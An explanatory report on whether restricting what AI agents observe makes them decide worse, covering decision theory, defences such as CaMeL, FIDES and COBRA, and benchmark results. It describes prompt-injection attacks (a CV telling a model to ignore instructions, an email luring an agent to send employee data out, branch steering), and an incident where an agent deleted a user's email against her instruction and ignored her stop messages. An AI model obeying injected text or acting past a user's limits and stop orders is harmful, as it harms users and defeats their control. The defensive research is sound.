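# Does limiting what a capable AI agent observes make its decisions worse in unsafe ways?

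## What an agent observes, why its view is limited, and what theory predicts

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as sending email, running commands or deleting files. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent's observations are the information it receives before it acts, such as the user's request, a file it has opened, the reply from a database or the text of a web page. It can base its decisions only on these observations and what the model learned in training.

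Designers often limit what an agent observes on purpose. An agent cannot follow instructions in a hostile email it never reads or leak a password it never receives. But the same limits can leave it acting confidently on incomplete information. A proof published in the 1950s shows that an ideal reasoner never gains by turning down free information. Security engineers who hide text from their agents assume, with good reason, that withholding information can help. The two positions rest on different assumptions about the reasoner and the source of the information, so whether a limit helps depends largely on which assumptions hold in a given case.

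### States, observations and beliefs

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent comes across a storage volume, a block of disk that some program may or may not still be using. The volume is either live or dead. The agent cannot see which. It can see the volume's name, its age and its access log. The term for this is partial observability: the agent acts on observations that do not reveal the full state of the world. In the usual mathematical model, an agent sums up its position in a belief state, which is a probability for each state the world might be in:

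b(s) = P(the world is in state s, given everything the agent has done and observed so far)

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes how this belief should change at each step. The agent first adjusts the probability of each state to account for the possible effects of its own action. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and rescales the results so they sum to one. The agent can choose the best action from this belief alone, without the rest of its history.

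Suppose one in a hundred volumes of this kind is live. A dead volume's monthly access log is always empty, while a live volume's is empty one month in 200. The agent opens last month's log and finds it empty. The probability that a volume is live and has an empty log is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, compared with 0.99 that it is dead and has an empty log. The empty log therefore lowers the probability that this volume is live from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000.

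The answer changes if the company has two data centres, the log covers only one of them, and any program that uses the volume runs in the other. An empty log is then just as likely for a live volume as for a dead one, so the probability that the volume is live should stay at 1 in 100. An agent that knows about the gap will keep that estimate, but an agent that sees the same log and assumes it is complete will lower its estimate to 1 in 20,000, which is wrong by a factor of 200.

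Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that language-model agents usually keep a growing text log rather than an explicit belief, and have to work out the odds from it again at every step. Two histories that support the same belief can lead to different actions just because they are worded differently.

### Why designers restrict the view

The main security reason to limit what an agent observes is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Programmers can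 fix the underlying cause of SQL injection, the older attack in the title, because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it processes all of its input as text from which to predict the next piece. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

Hiding hostile text from an agent blocks attacks, but only those made through that text. Some designs go further and split the agent in two, so that the planner, which chooses the actions, never sees untrusted content.

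Another reason to limit what an agent observes is that it can't leak secrets it never had. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks the company sees against ChatGPT try to get the assistant to take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party.

The remaining reason is that a language model has a context window, a limited amount of text that it can take into account at once. When a long job exceeds this limit, the software around the model drops part of the history or replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent can then lose a fact because it was old or because the summary left it out, without anyone deciding to withhold it.

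An agent that lacks information may leave its task undone or commit an unsafe error, meaning a mistake that causes harm. For example, an agent asked to free disk space may stop because it cannot tell whether a volume is in use. The disk stays full, but someone can usually fix that the next day. Deleting a volume that holds the payroll database is far worse, and a test that scores both outcomes as failures misses the difference. Which outcome a restricted view produces depends a good deal on whether the agent knows that something is missing. If it knows that its log covers only half the company, it has a reason to stop or ask. If it doesn't, it has no such reason, and each page of the log that shows no activity makes it more confident that the volume is unused.

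### Good's theorem

The classic result on the value of information is named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that the better-informed choice has at least as high an expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and an independent proof in Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

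The proof takes a few lines. Let a stand for the acts open to the agent and e for the possible results of an observation. Write P(e) for the probability of each result, and EU(a, e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen e. An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every case:

value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a, e)

An agent that looks first may pick a different act for each result:

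value of looking first = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a, e)

For each result e, the best act given e is at least as good as any act the agent might have fixed in advance. This also holds on average over all the results, so the second line (the expected maximum) is at least as large as the first (the maximum expectation). In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set the best tax regime for each American state separately. The total cannot be lower than under a single regime for the whole country.

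The gain is zero if the same act is best whatever the observation turns out to be, and positive otherwise. Good also extended the argument to evidence that a person already has on file. Consulting a record is an observation, so one should do it if it takes almost no time or resources. For an agent, the argument therefore covers its own history as well as the outside world. The theorem is about expected gain, so even accurate evidence can mislead in a particular case.

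### Blackwell's generalisation

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, but studying restricted views usually requires comparing a fuller view with a poorer one, as David Blackwell did. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one source of observations more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. He showed that this holds whenever adding noise to the richer source can produce the poorer one, but he could prove the converse only where the world has two possible states. Others later proved the general equivalence of the two conditions for finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

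The noisy version is now called a garbling. For example, a thermometer reading rounded to the nearest ten degrees is a garbling of the exact reading. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as an equivalence between three conditions: the poorer source is a garbling of the richer one; every strategy available with the poorer source is also available with the richer one; and every Bayesian decision-maker, with any starting beliefs and any losses, rates the richer source at least as highly as the poorer one.

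This covers most of what engineers do to an agent's input, because a summary, a redacted page and a truncated log are all computed from the full record and are therefore garblings of it. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to panels of language models that vote or debate. The panel's verdict is a function of what its members separately know, so an ideal reasoner would rather have their pooled evidence than their verdict. However, this ordering of views is only partial. If one view includes the email and another includes the server logs, neither need be a garbling of the other, and which view is better then depends on the decision.

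All of this assumes that the Bayesian agent knows how its source is garbled. If it does, Good's theorem applies to the garbled source too, and the agent does at least as well as it would with no observation, because it can ignore the source. An agent without that knowledge has no such guarantee. If it mistakes half a log for the whole log, for example, it can do worse than an agent with no log.

### What the theorem takes for granted

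Good's proof assumes that the observation is free, and that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best act given those beliefs. It also assumes that the agent knows how far to trust the source, and that nobody else behaves differently because the agent looked.

Information is "free" here only if getting it takes no money or time and knowing it does no harm. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can find out beforehand who the villain is. The reader would rather not, since knowing would spoil the novel.

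*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) gives a small example of incorrect updating. The world is in state a, b or c. A bet wins 1 in state b and loses 1 in the other two. The agent receives a true but incomplete message about the state and takes it at face value.

| True state | Probability | States the agent considers possible | Result of betting | What the agent expects from betting |
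| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2/7 | a, b | −1 | +1/5 |
| b | 3/7 | b | +1 | +1 |
| c | 2/7 | b, c | −1 | +1/5 |

The bet looks good in all three states, so the agent always takes it and loses 1/7 on average. With no message, the agent would have calculated this average loss and declined. Its mistake is to consider only the literal content of the message. "It is a or b" arrives only when the state is a, because in state b the message would have been "it is b". A careful reasoner would rule out b because "it is b" did not arrive, but Geanakoplos argues that most people do not reason this way. The agent with half a log makes a related error when it takes an empty page to mean that nothing happened.

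Ahmed and Salow think that information can hurt even without such a lapse. In their example, a clock has one hand and sixty unmarked positions, and a viewer can read it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer puts two-thirds on "even" and pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the position is even, which loses because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, with the viewer betting on "odd" when the hand is at an even one. Someone who never looked would put one-half on "even" and keep the 60 cents. The example depends on the disputed claim that a viewer can receive evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is. This claim seems less strange for language models than for people, because the models have no explicit record of what their input supports.

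An agent that updates its beliefs imperfectly can make better decisions when it observes less, and there is some direct evidence of this. Chattopadhayay and Halder built a separate module that computes the belief state and gave the language model only that, instead of the raw history. They tested it on a simulated network attack and on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which the player can listen at two doors, for a small penalty each time, before opening one of them, with a tiger behind one. In both, the agent earned higher returns and its stated probabilities were more accurate. Because the belief is a garbling of the history, an ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from the swap. To compute the belief, the module needs a correct model of the environment, which it had in these tests but which few real deployments have.

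The condition about trust doesn't require a reliable source, only that the agent is right about how reliable the source is. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a racing tipster. Suppose a horse has a 50% chance of winning, bets pay even money, and the tipster forecasts a win half the time. If the bettor correctly believes that the horse wins 70% of the races in which the tipster backs it, listening gains an average of 0.2 per race for each unit staked. If the tipster is useless and the bettor knows it, listening doesn't change the expected return. But if the bettor believes the 70% figure and the true figure is 40%, listening loses an average of 0.1 per race.

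The last condition concerns other people. In one of Schwarz's cases, a predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window before choosing. If she expects a look, she puts $1 in the black box; if not, she puts $2 in the white box. The chooser thinks each prediction equally likely. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice itself brings about. A chooser who doesn't look takes the white box and expects $1. A chooser who looks becomes sure that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, but before looking could expect only 50 cents from doing so. Game theorists have long known of similar cases, in which a better-informed player ends up with less. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objected that such examples compare two different games. He showed that when both situations are part of one larger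 game, a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium if only that player's information improves. This suggests that the loss comes from how others respond to a player's knowledge, not from the knowledge itself. The same issue arises in the off-switch game, a model in which a machine decides whether to let a human switch it off, when the machine and the human observe different things.

### Why prompt injection breaks the assumptions

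The proof assumes that the agent chooses the act that is best for the user after every possible observation. A successful injection breaks this assumption for at least one observation, such as an email that makes the agent do what the attacker wants. In the formula for looking first, the term for that observation is then no longer a maximum, and if it is low enough, the loss can outweigh the gains from all the other observations.

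The attacker also lies about the source. OpenAI reproduces an email from 2025 that looks like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring. It says the assistant is fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and should submit a name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research into the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters rarely catch such messages because detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

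Attackers also adapt to agents. They would not write that email if no agents read email, and OpenAI describes how their attacks took on the methods of con artists as models stopped following blunt commands. The messages an agent has already seen are therefore a poor guide to the next one. Reading a message also carries risk once the agent holds anything worth stealing.

A rough calculation shows how strong the case for hiding messages from an agent can be. Let v be the benefit of reading a message when nothing goes wrong, H the harm a hijacked agent does, and q the chance that a given message hijacks it. Reading is better than not reading only if (1 − q)v is more than qH, which means that q must be below v/(v + H). If v = 1 and H = 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If attacks work half the time, not reading is then the better policy when at least one message in 500 is hostile.

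None of this refutes Good, because an ideal reasoner would read the same email, conclude that somebody was attacking the company, and be better off for knowing it. The calculation takes H as given, but designers can lower H without hiding anything from the agent. David C recommends a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. When ChatGPT is about to send what it learned in a conversation to an outside address, OpenAI's software either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Both measures restrict what the agent can do without limiting what it observes, which is probably the better choice for many agents.

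### Delete or ask

Back to the storage volume, and to an observation that is not quite free. The agent may delete the volume now, or first ask its owner at a cost c, which covers the delay and the interruption. If it deletes a live volume, the company loses L. With probability p that the volume is live, deleting at once has an expected loss of pL. Asking costs c and, if the owner answers correctly, nothing more. Asking is therefore better than deleting whenever pL > c, that is, whenever

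p > c/L

With c = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. An agent that is 99.9% sure the volume is dead should ask, while one that is 99.995% sure, less than a tenth of a percentage point more, should delete it.

The access log can move the agent's estimate below this threshold. If the log is complete and empty, p falls to about 1 in 20,000, and deleting is correct, with an expected loss of 0.05. If the log silently omits the second data centre, the agent reaches the same estimate and deletes, but the real probability is still 1 in 100 and the expected loss is 10, a hundred times the loss from asking. An agent with no log would have kept its estimate of 1 in 100, asked, and lost 0.1.

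The agent could also leave the volume alone. If freeing the space is worth 1 and p = 1 in 100, doing nothing forgoes 0.99 on average. That is nearly ten times the loss from asking but about a tenth of the expected loss from deleting, so an agent that cannot ask, but accounts for its limited information, should leave the disk full. In this case, the restricted view makes the agent less useful but does no harm.

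Asking the owner helps only to the extent that the answer is reliable. If the owner wrongly calls a live volume dead one time in a hundred, the expected loss from asking at p = 1 in 100 doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If an attacker controls the answer and always approves the deletion, the expected loss rises to 10.1, slightly worse than deleting without asking.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the general rule, which goes back to work on information value in the 1960s. An agent should take the information-gathering step whose expected improvement to the later decision most exceeds its cost, and act at once if no step is worth its cost. The paper adds that the rule can only rank the steps a designer has provided. It compares an agent without the right step to someone who sees only one face of a Rubik's cube and cannot work out the colours on the others by reasoning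 about that face.

The rule also needs a p that is well calibrated, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This is hard to establish at these stakes. To show with the usual 95% confidence that an agent errs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deletions of this kind, its developers would need to see about 30,000 of them in a row without a mistake.

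## Planners that never see untrusted content: CaMeL and its successors

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into one model that reads untrusted text and another, the planner, that chooses the actions. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built this idea into a system called CaMeL and added information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and blocks actions that would send the data somewhere its labels don't allow.

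CaMeL's planner chooses every action without reading the emails or web pages those actions concern, so it is a good test of how much an agent loses when it can't see such content.

### One email task, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. Any of those emails might tell the agent to send private mail to an outsider.

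In CaMeL the planner receives the request and a list of tools, and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
emails  = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
manager = look_up_manager(user)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It searches the mailbox and stores what it finds as "emails", with a label that records the source of the text and who may read it. It then passes the emails to the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return an answer. The interpreter stores the answer as "summary", with a label that combines the labels of all its inputs. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol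 may read a summary of both.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that determines whether this tool may run with this data. A policy for sending email might block the email unless the address came from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to read the text.

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the newest message to a stranger. This may well corrupt the quarantined model's output. But *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains that the injection cannot reach the planner and can only change the value of a variable. The program contains no line that forwards mail to strangers, and the quarantined model cannot add one.

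The attacker can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and a false one would be worse. The labels record where the summary came from, but the system does not check whether it is accurate.

### FIDES: one step at a time

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a less rigid version called FIDES. Its planner sees the result of each action before choosing the next, but FIDES first replaces any untrusted part of the result with a variable name. The planner might learn that the search found three emails and when they arrived, but see only variable names in place of the subject lines and text. It can pass those names to other tools without seeing what they stand for.

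So a FIDES planner can react to trusted information it receives during the task, whereas CaMeL's planner must decide everything in advance. A FIDES planner can also learn something about the hidden text in two ways.

In FIDES, the planner can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in their emails, the planner needs only a yes or no on whether the emails propose one. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but cannot fit instructions into it. The planner can also open the variable and read the text. FIDES then treats the planner as untrusted, and the policies block it from consequential actions such as moving money.

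In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### What the restriction costs

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Testers plant the attacker goals in the data that the tools return.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, with task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%. These descriptions can both be right, because the loss varies greatly with the type of task, as the FIDES results below show. The figures are for OpenAI's o1 model with no attack under way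 and, except in the first row, give the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

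FIDES trails the undefended agent by 5.5 points on workplace tasks and by 40 points on banking tasks, roughly in line with the first row, which counts the tasks whose steps depend on the data. A user might say "pay the bill in this file" or "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". CaMeL's planner can't write a program for these requests because the steps are in text it must not read. FIDES can open the file, but the policy then blocks the payment, which the user can still make by hand. Costa and colleagues examined the failures of an older model, GPT-4o, and found that most were of this intended kind.

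The agent in the third row reads everything but has to obey the same policies. It does worse than FIDES in three of the four settings, because reading almost any message bars it from acting afterwards. So when the policies are enforced, hiding data helps the agent finish its work.

With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. The checks were needed for complete protection because, without them, nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and carrying on.

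### Asking a person to vouch for the data

Kolluri and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost tasks by involving the user. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, is built on FIDES, but its planner is given the labels and policies and can take them into account. When it has to read hidden text, it can ask the user to endorse that text as trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

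With the newer GPT-5, the planners that see less completed more tasks on AgentDojo. Without human help, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks and FIDES 57.1%, compared with 35.1% for an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action. When the agents could ask without limit, they completed 80.0%, 78.9% and 72.3% respectively. PRUDENTIA needed about 7 interventions over the whole benchmark, while FIDES needed 41 and the ordinary agent 52.

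No people took part in these tests, however. The experimenters ran the tasks without attacks and assumed a user would approve whatever the agent asked for. Endorsement also concentrates the risk, because a user who vouches for a hostile email clears everything the agent then does because of it, while ten separate approvals give the user ten chances to notice the attack. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see many such prompts start to click through them, so it is unclear how much those extra chances help.

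Their other experiment is one of the better pieces of evidence that an agent can decide better when it sees less. It used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages that contain hostile instructions. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site, while none diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed more of the users' tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and as many in the eighth. With o4-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9%. Kolluri and colleagues explain that the injected instructions often confused the ordinary agent, while PRUDENTIA's planner never saw them. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so hiding the text here removed a distraction without withholding information the planner needed.

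### Planning without sight of the screen

In CaMeL-NOVA, a computer-use system from Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (January 2026), the planner writes the entire program before any model has seen the screen. Computer-use agents seem especially ill-suited to this design because they normally work a desktop as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and looking again.

The planner cannot see whether a browser is already open or a cookie notice covers the page, so it has to write a branch for each possibility. Foerster and colleagues instruct it to write every step in the same order, which they call observe, verify, act. First, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A quarantined model then compares the description with a condition the planner predicted, such as "the login page is open", and the answer determines which branch of the program runs. The program clicks or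 types only after this check.

These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run. The design solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts when the planner's prompt included the observe-verify-act instructions and other guidance, and 11 without them.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally, had solved 109 of the tasks that the benchmark can score automatically. Under the blind planner, it solved 62 of those (57%) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. A benchmark can start each attempt from a clean machine, but a user has to live with the effects of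 the failed attempts. The ordinary agent was also easier to match because a cap of 15 steps had held it to 37.7% on OSWorld, well below its published 58.1%.

The smaller UI-TARS model scores 24.4% without isolation. With isolation, it scores 22% on a single attempt and 29.0% when allowed three. Unlike the ordinary version, the isolated version also has a stronger model to do its planning.

Foerster and colleagues also built a FIDES version, which plans one step at a time, calling the planner again with the full history at each step. On a shared set of 60 tasks, it solved 67% within five attempts, compared with 65% for CaMeL-NOVA. However, it used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units in which models read and write text) as an undefended agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many.

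### Branch steering

If a plan has 40 branches, an attacker can try to control which one runs. For example, a plan might buy an item if the price is below a limit and otherwise stop. The attacker cannot add an action to this plan, but anyone who can make the vision model misread the price can choose the branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The guarantee about the plan still holds, because the planner wrote every action the agent takes, but the user ends up with a purchase they did not want.

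The weakness arises because the planner writes each branch assuming that the observation selecting it will be roughly true, and cannot revise that assumption once the program is running. Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and getting a second model's judgment, and found attacks that got past both.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) offers a stronger defence called COBRA. The planner attaches limits to every branch before any model observes anything. These limits specify which sites the branch may contact and, where possible, which operations it may perform and with what values. The same click can open a preview or submit a payment, so COBRA checks the network request that the click produces and blocks it if it falls outside the current branch's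 limits.

To test this, Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 101 tasks. In the 74 attack cases that all the systems could run, the attack succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent, 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA and never against COBRA. Hiding the screen from the planner therefore gave almost no protection by itself against this type of attack. On the same tasks without an attack, COBRA's success rate was 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's, and it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. COBRA's perfect score deserves some caution because its designers wrote the benchmark, but it also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other groups.

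COBRA needs an approved description of a site's operations to stop attacks that misuse them. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, and in that condition all 14 WASP attacks that misused an operation on a permitted site succeeded. COBRA also cannot check the price if a shop's checkout request lists item numbers but no total. It does not verify that the observation that selected a branch was true, but it limits the damage if the observation was false.

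COBRA's tests also give the cleanest estimate of how much performance drops when the planner can't see untrusted content, because in some of them the same model did both jobs. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% under COBRA, a relative drop of about 24%. Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%, a relative drop of about 39%.

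If a request leaves out a value that matters for security, COBRA's planner is meant to ask the user for it before committing to a plan. For example, when told to ship an order strictly to the saved address, it asked what the address was. It asked in 20 of 22 such cases, and asked no needless questions in 11 cases where the request was complete. In a follow-up with a simulated user, COBRA completed 10 of 11 harmless tasks when the user supplied the missing value. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it stopped in all 11 without doing harm, which is inconvenient but the right outcome when the planner lacks the information it needs.

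### Label creep

Labels accumulate over a long job, a problem security researchers call label creep. Anything computed from both secret and public data counts as secret, so more and more of what the agents handle becomes restricted, and the policies block more of what they try to do.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (November 2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated how sensitivity labels spread through teams of agents that pass work to one another. In the main experiment, five agents divided up tasks of 20 tool calls, and some of those calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. An agent that received labelled material, even just to pass it on, kept the label permanently. The researchers arranged the agents in nine networks, including a ring, a star and a full mesh in which every agent can contact every other, and simulated ten million runs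 on each. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

Networks with a higher density (the fraction of possible direct links that exist) lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss. In a dense network, a message goes straight to the agent that needs it. In a star, it passes through the hub, which then carries the message's label into everything else it handles. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. But each extra link is another channel to monitor, and even a network with exactly the links a task required lost a good deal. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will also need a safe way to lower labels.

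The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on nine data points, one for each network. The simulation used no language model, and its measure counts a labelled call as a loss even where a real policy would have allowed it. The simulation shows how labels spread under strict rules, but not how often real agents would be blocked or what they would do then.

### Fixed rules and rules that depend on context

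The case for restriction is that its guarantees hold even when a model is fooled. Most other defences train a model to ignore injected instructions or use a classifier to spot them, and a determined attacker can usually find a message that works. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study whose attacks beat one combination of trained defences every time and twelve other defences with similar ease. CaMeL does not have to recognise an attack. Because it fixes the plan in advance, the user can also inspect the plan before anything happens. The guarantee assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that the labels are correct, but engineers can check at least the tools and the labels.

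The case against is that a label records where text came from, which often doesn't determine whether the agent should act on it. For example, the instructions in a bill are untrusted text, but they are also what the user wants carried out. Foerster and colleagues add that policies take expertise to write and that people differ in what they are willing to share. They expect that a trained model will have to set some of the rules, and it may set them wrongly. Kolluri and colleagues found the same difficulty with secrecy. They let users endorse a document as trustworthy but not declare it fit to share in general, because whether sharing is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

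A security system can take context into account, but if that context comes from untrusted text, the attacker regains control. COBRA takes it from the user's request and the user's answers to its questions, before any untrusted text arrives. This order seems right, but the guarantee then depends on how well the planner translates a request into limits. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 cases by hand and found the limits right in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one.

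### Errors that the benchmarks do not count

All of these systems keep untrusted content from the planner, but the tests measure little of what it does wrong as a result. AgentDojo records whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. OSWorld records only completion. COBRA's benchmark checks for harmful outcomes, but only the one each attack was meant to cause. None of them counts the harm a planner does when it lacks a fact and nobody is attacking. An agent that stops because it cannot see enough scores zero, the same as one that pays the wrong person, while an agent that guesses correctly gets full marks.

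Planners do sometimes guess at content they can't see. One AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. Costa and colleagues report that the planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading any of the descriptions. The benchmark scored this as a success, and no policy blocked the change, because the planner had read nothing untrusted. If the payment had been rent, the agent would have changed the password unnecessarily.

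A simpler planner in the same study could never open a variable and was instructed to halt if it needed to see hidden data. But it recommended a highly rated hotel without having seen any ratings, and it identified a payment as a New Year's gift because it was the only one dated 1 January. Both guesses were right and counted as successes.

All of AgentDojo's travel tasks depend on text that this planner could not see. With GPT-4o, it still completed 43% of them, through guesses, lenient scoring and tasks where the correct response was to do nothing. With o1, a stronger model, it completed 2%, according to the study's tables. If o1 was halting as instructed, it was behaving much more safely than GPT-4o despite its far lower score. The study doesn't break down o1's failures, and its main text describes o1 as doing well on such tasks, which doesn't match its tables.

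Zingrillo and colleagues identify a more serious possibility, that COBRA could let an agent send the same payment twice. A plan may include a fallback for when a tool does not respond, such as making the same request through the website. If the first request went through and only the confirmation was lost, the fallback repeats the request. COBRA might not stop this because it checks each request against the limits of its branch but does not count requests. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

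A test for such errors would not be hard to build. It would give planners ordinary tasks with no attacker, hide a fact that the right action depends on, and record separately how often they stop, ask, guess correctly or do something harmful. The 22 incomplete requests in COBRA's evaluation come closest to such a test, but they are too few to reliably detect errors that matter even at a rate of one in several thousand.

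## An inbox deleted after the agent's history was summarised

CaMeL's designers withhold information from its planner to keep attackers out. In February 2026, an agent that was not under attack apparently lost an instruction from its user because its history was summarised when the session grew too long, and it went on to delete her email.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email in some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

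The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, including a screenshot in which she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept running commands to clear out everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that her post had close to 10 million views by early March.

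Yue wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as her own account. TechCrunch, in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, reported that it could not independently verify what happened.

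Compaction is a plausible cause of the deletions, but perhaps not the only one. In Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, the agent afterwards says that it remembered the instruction and violated it. That is weak evidence, because a language model asked about a mistake will often agree with the user's description of it. The ignored stop messages are harder to explain by compaction. Yue sent them after the deletions had begun, so the compaction that lost her first instruction can't have removed them. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

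### Replacing a history with a summary

Compaction usually starts once a session has filled 90–95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The model doing the task usually writes the summary too.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summarising histories of 100,000 tokens shortened them about 182-fold on average. The length of the summary hardly depends on the length of the history. In one set-up, a model wrote 533 tokens about sessions of 10,000 tokens and 631 about sessions ten times as long. The summary therefore has less room for each instruction as the agent does more.

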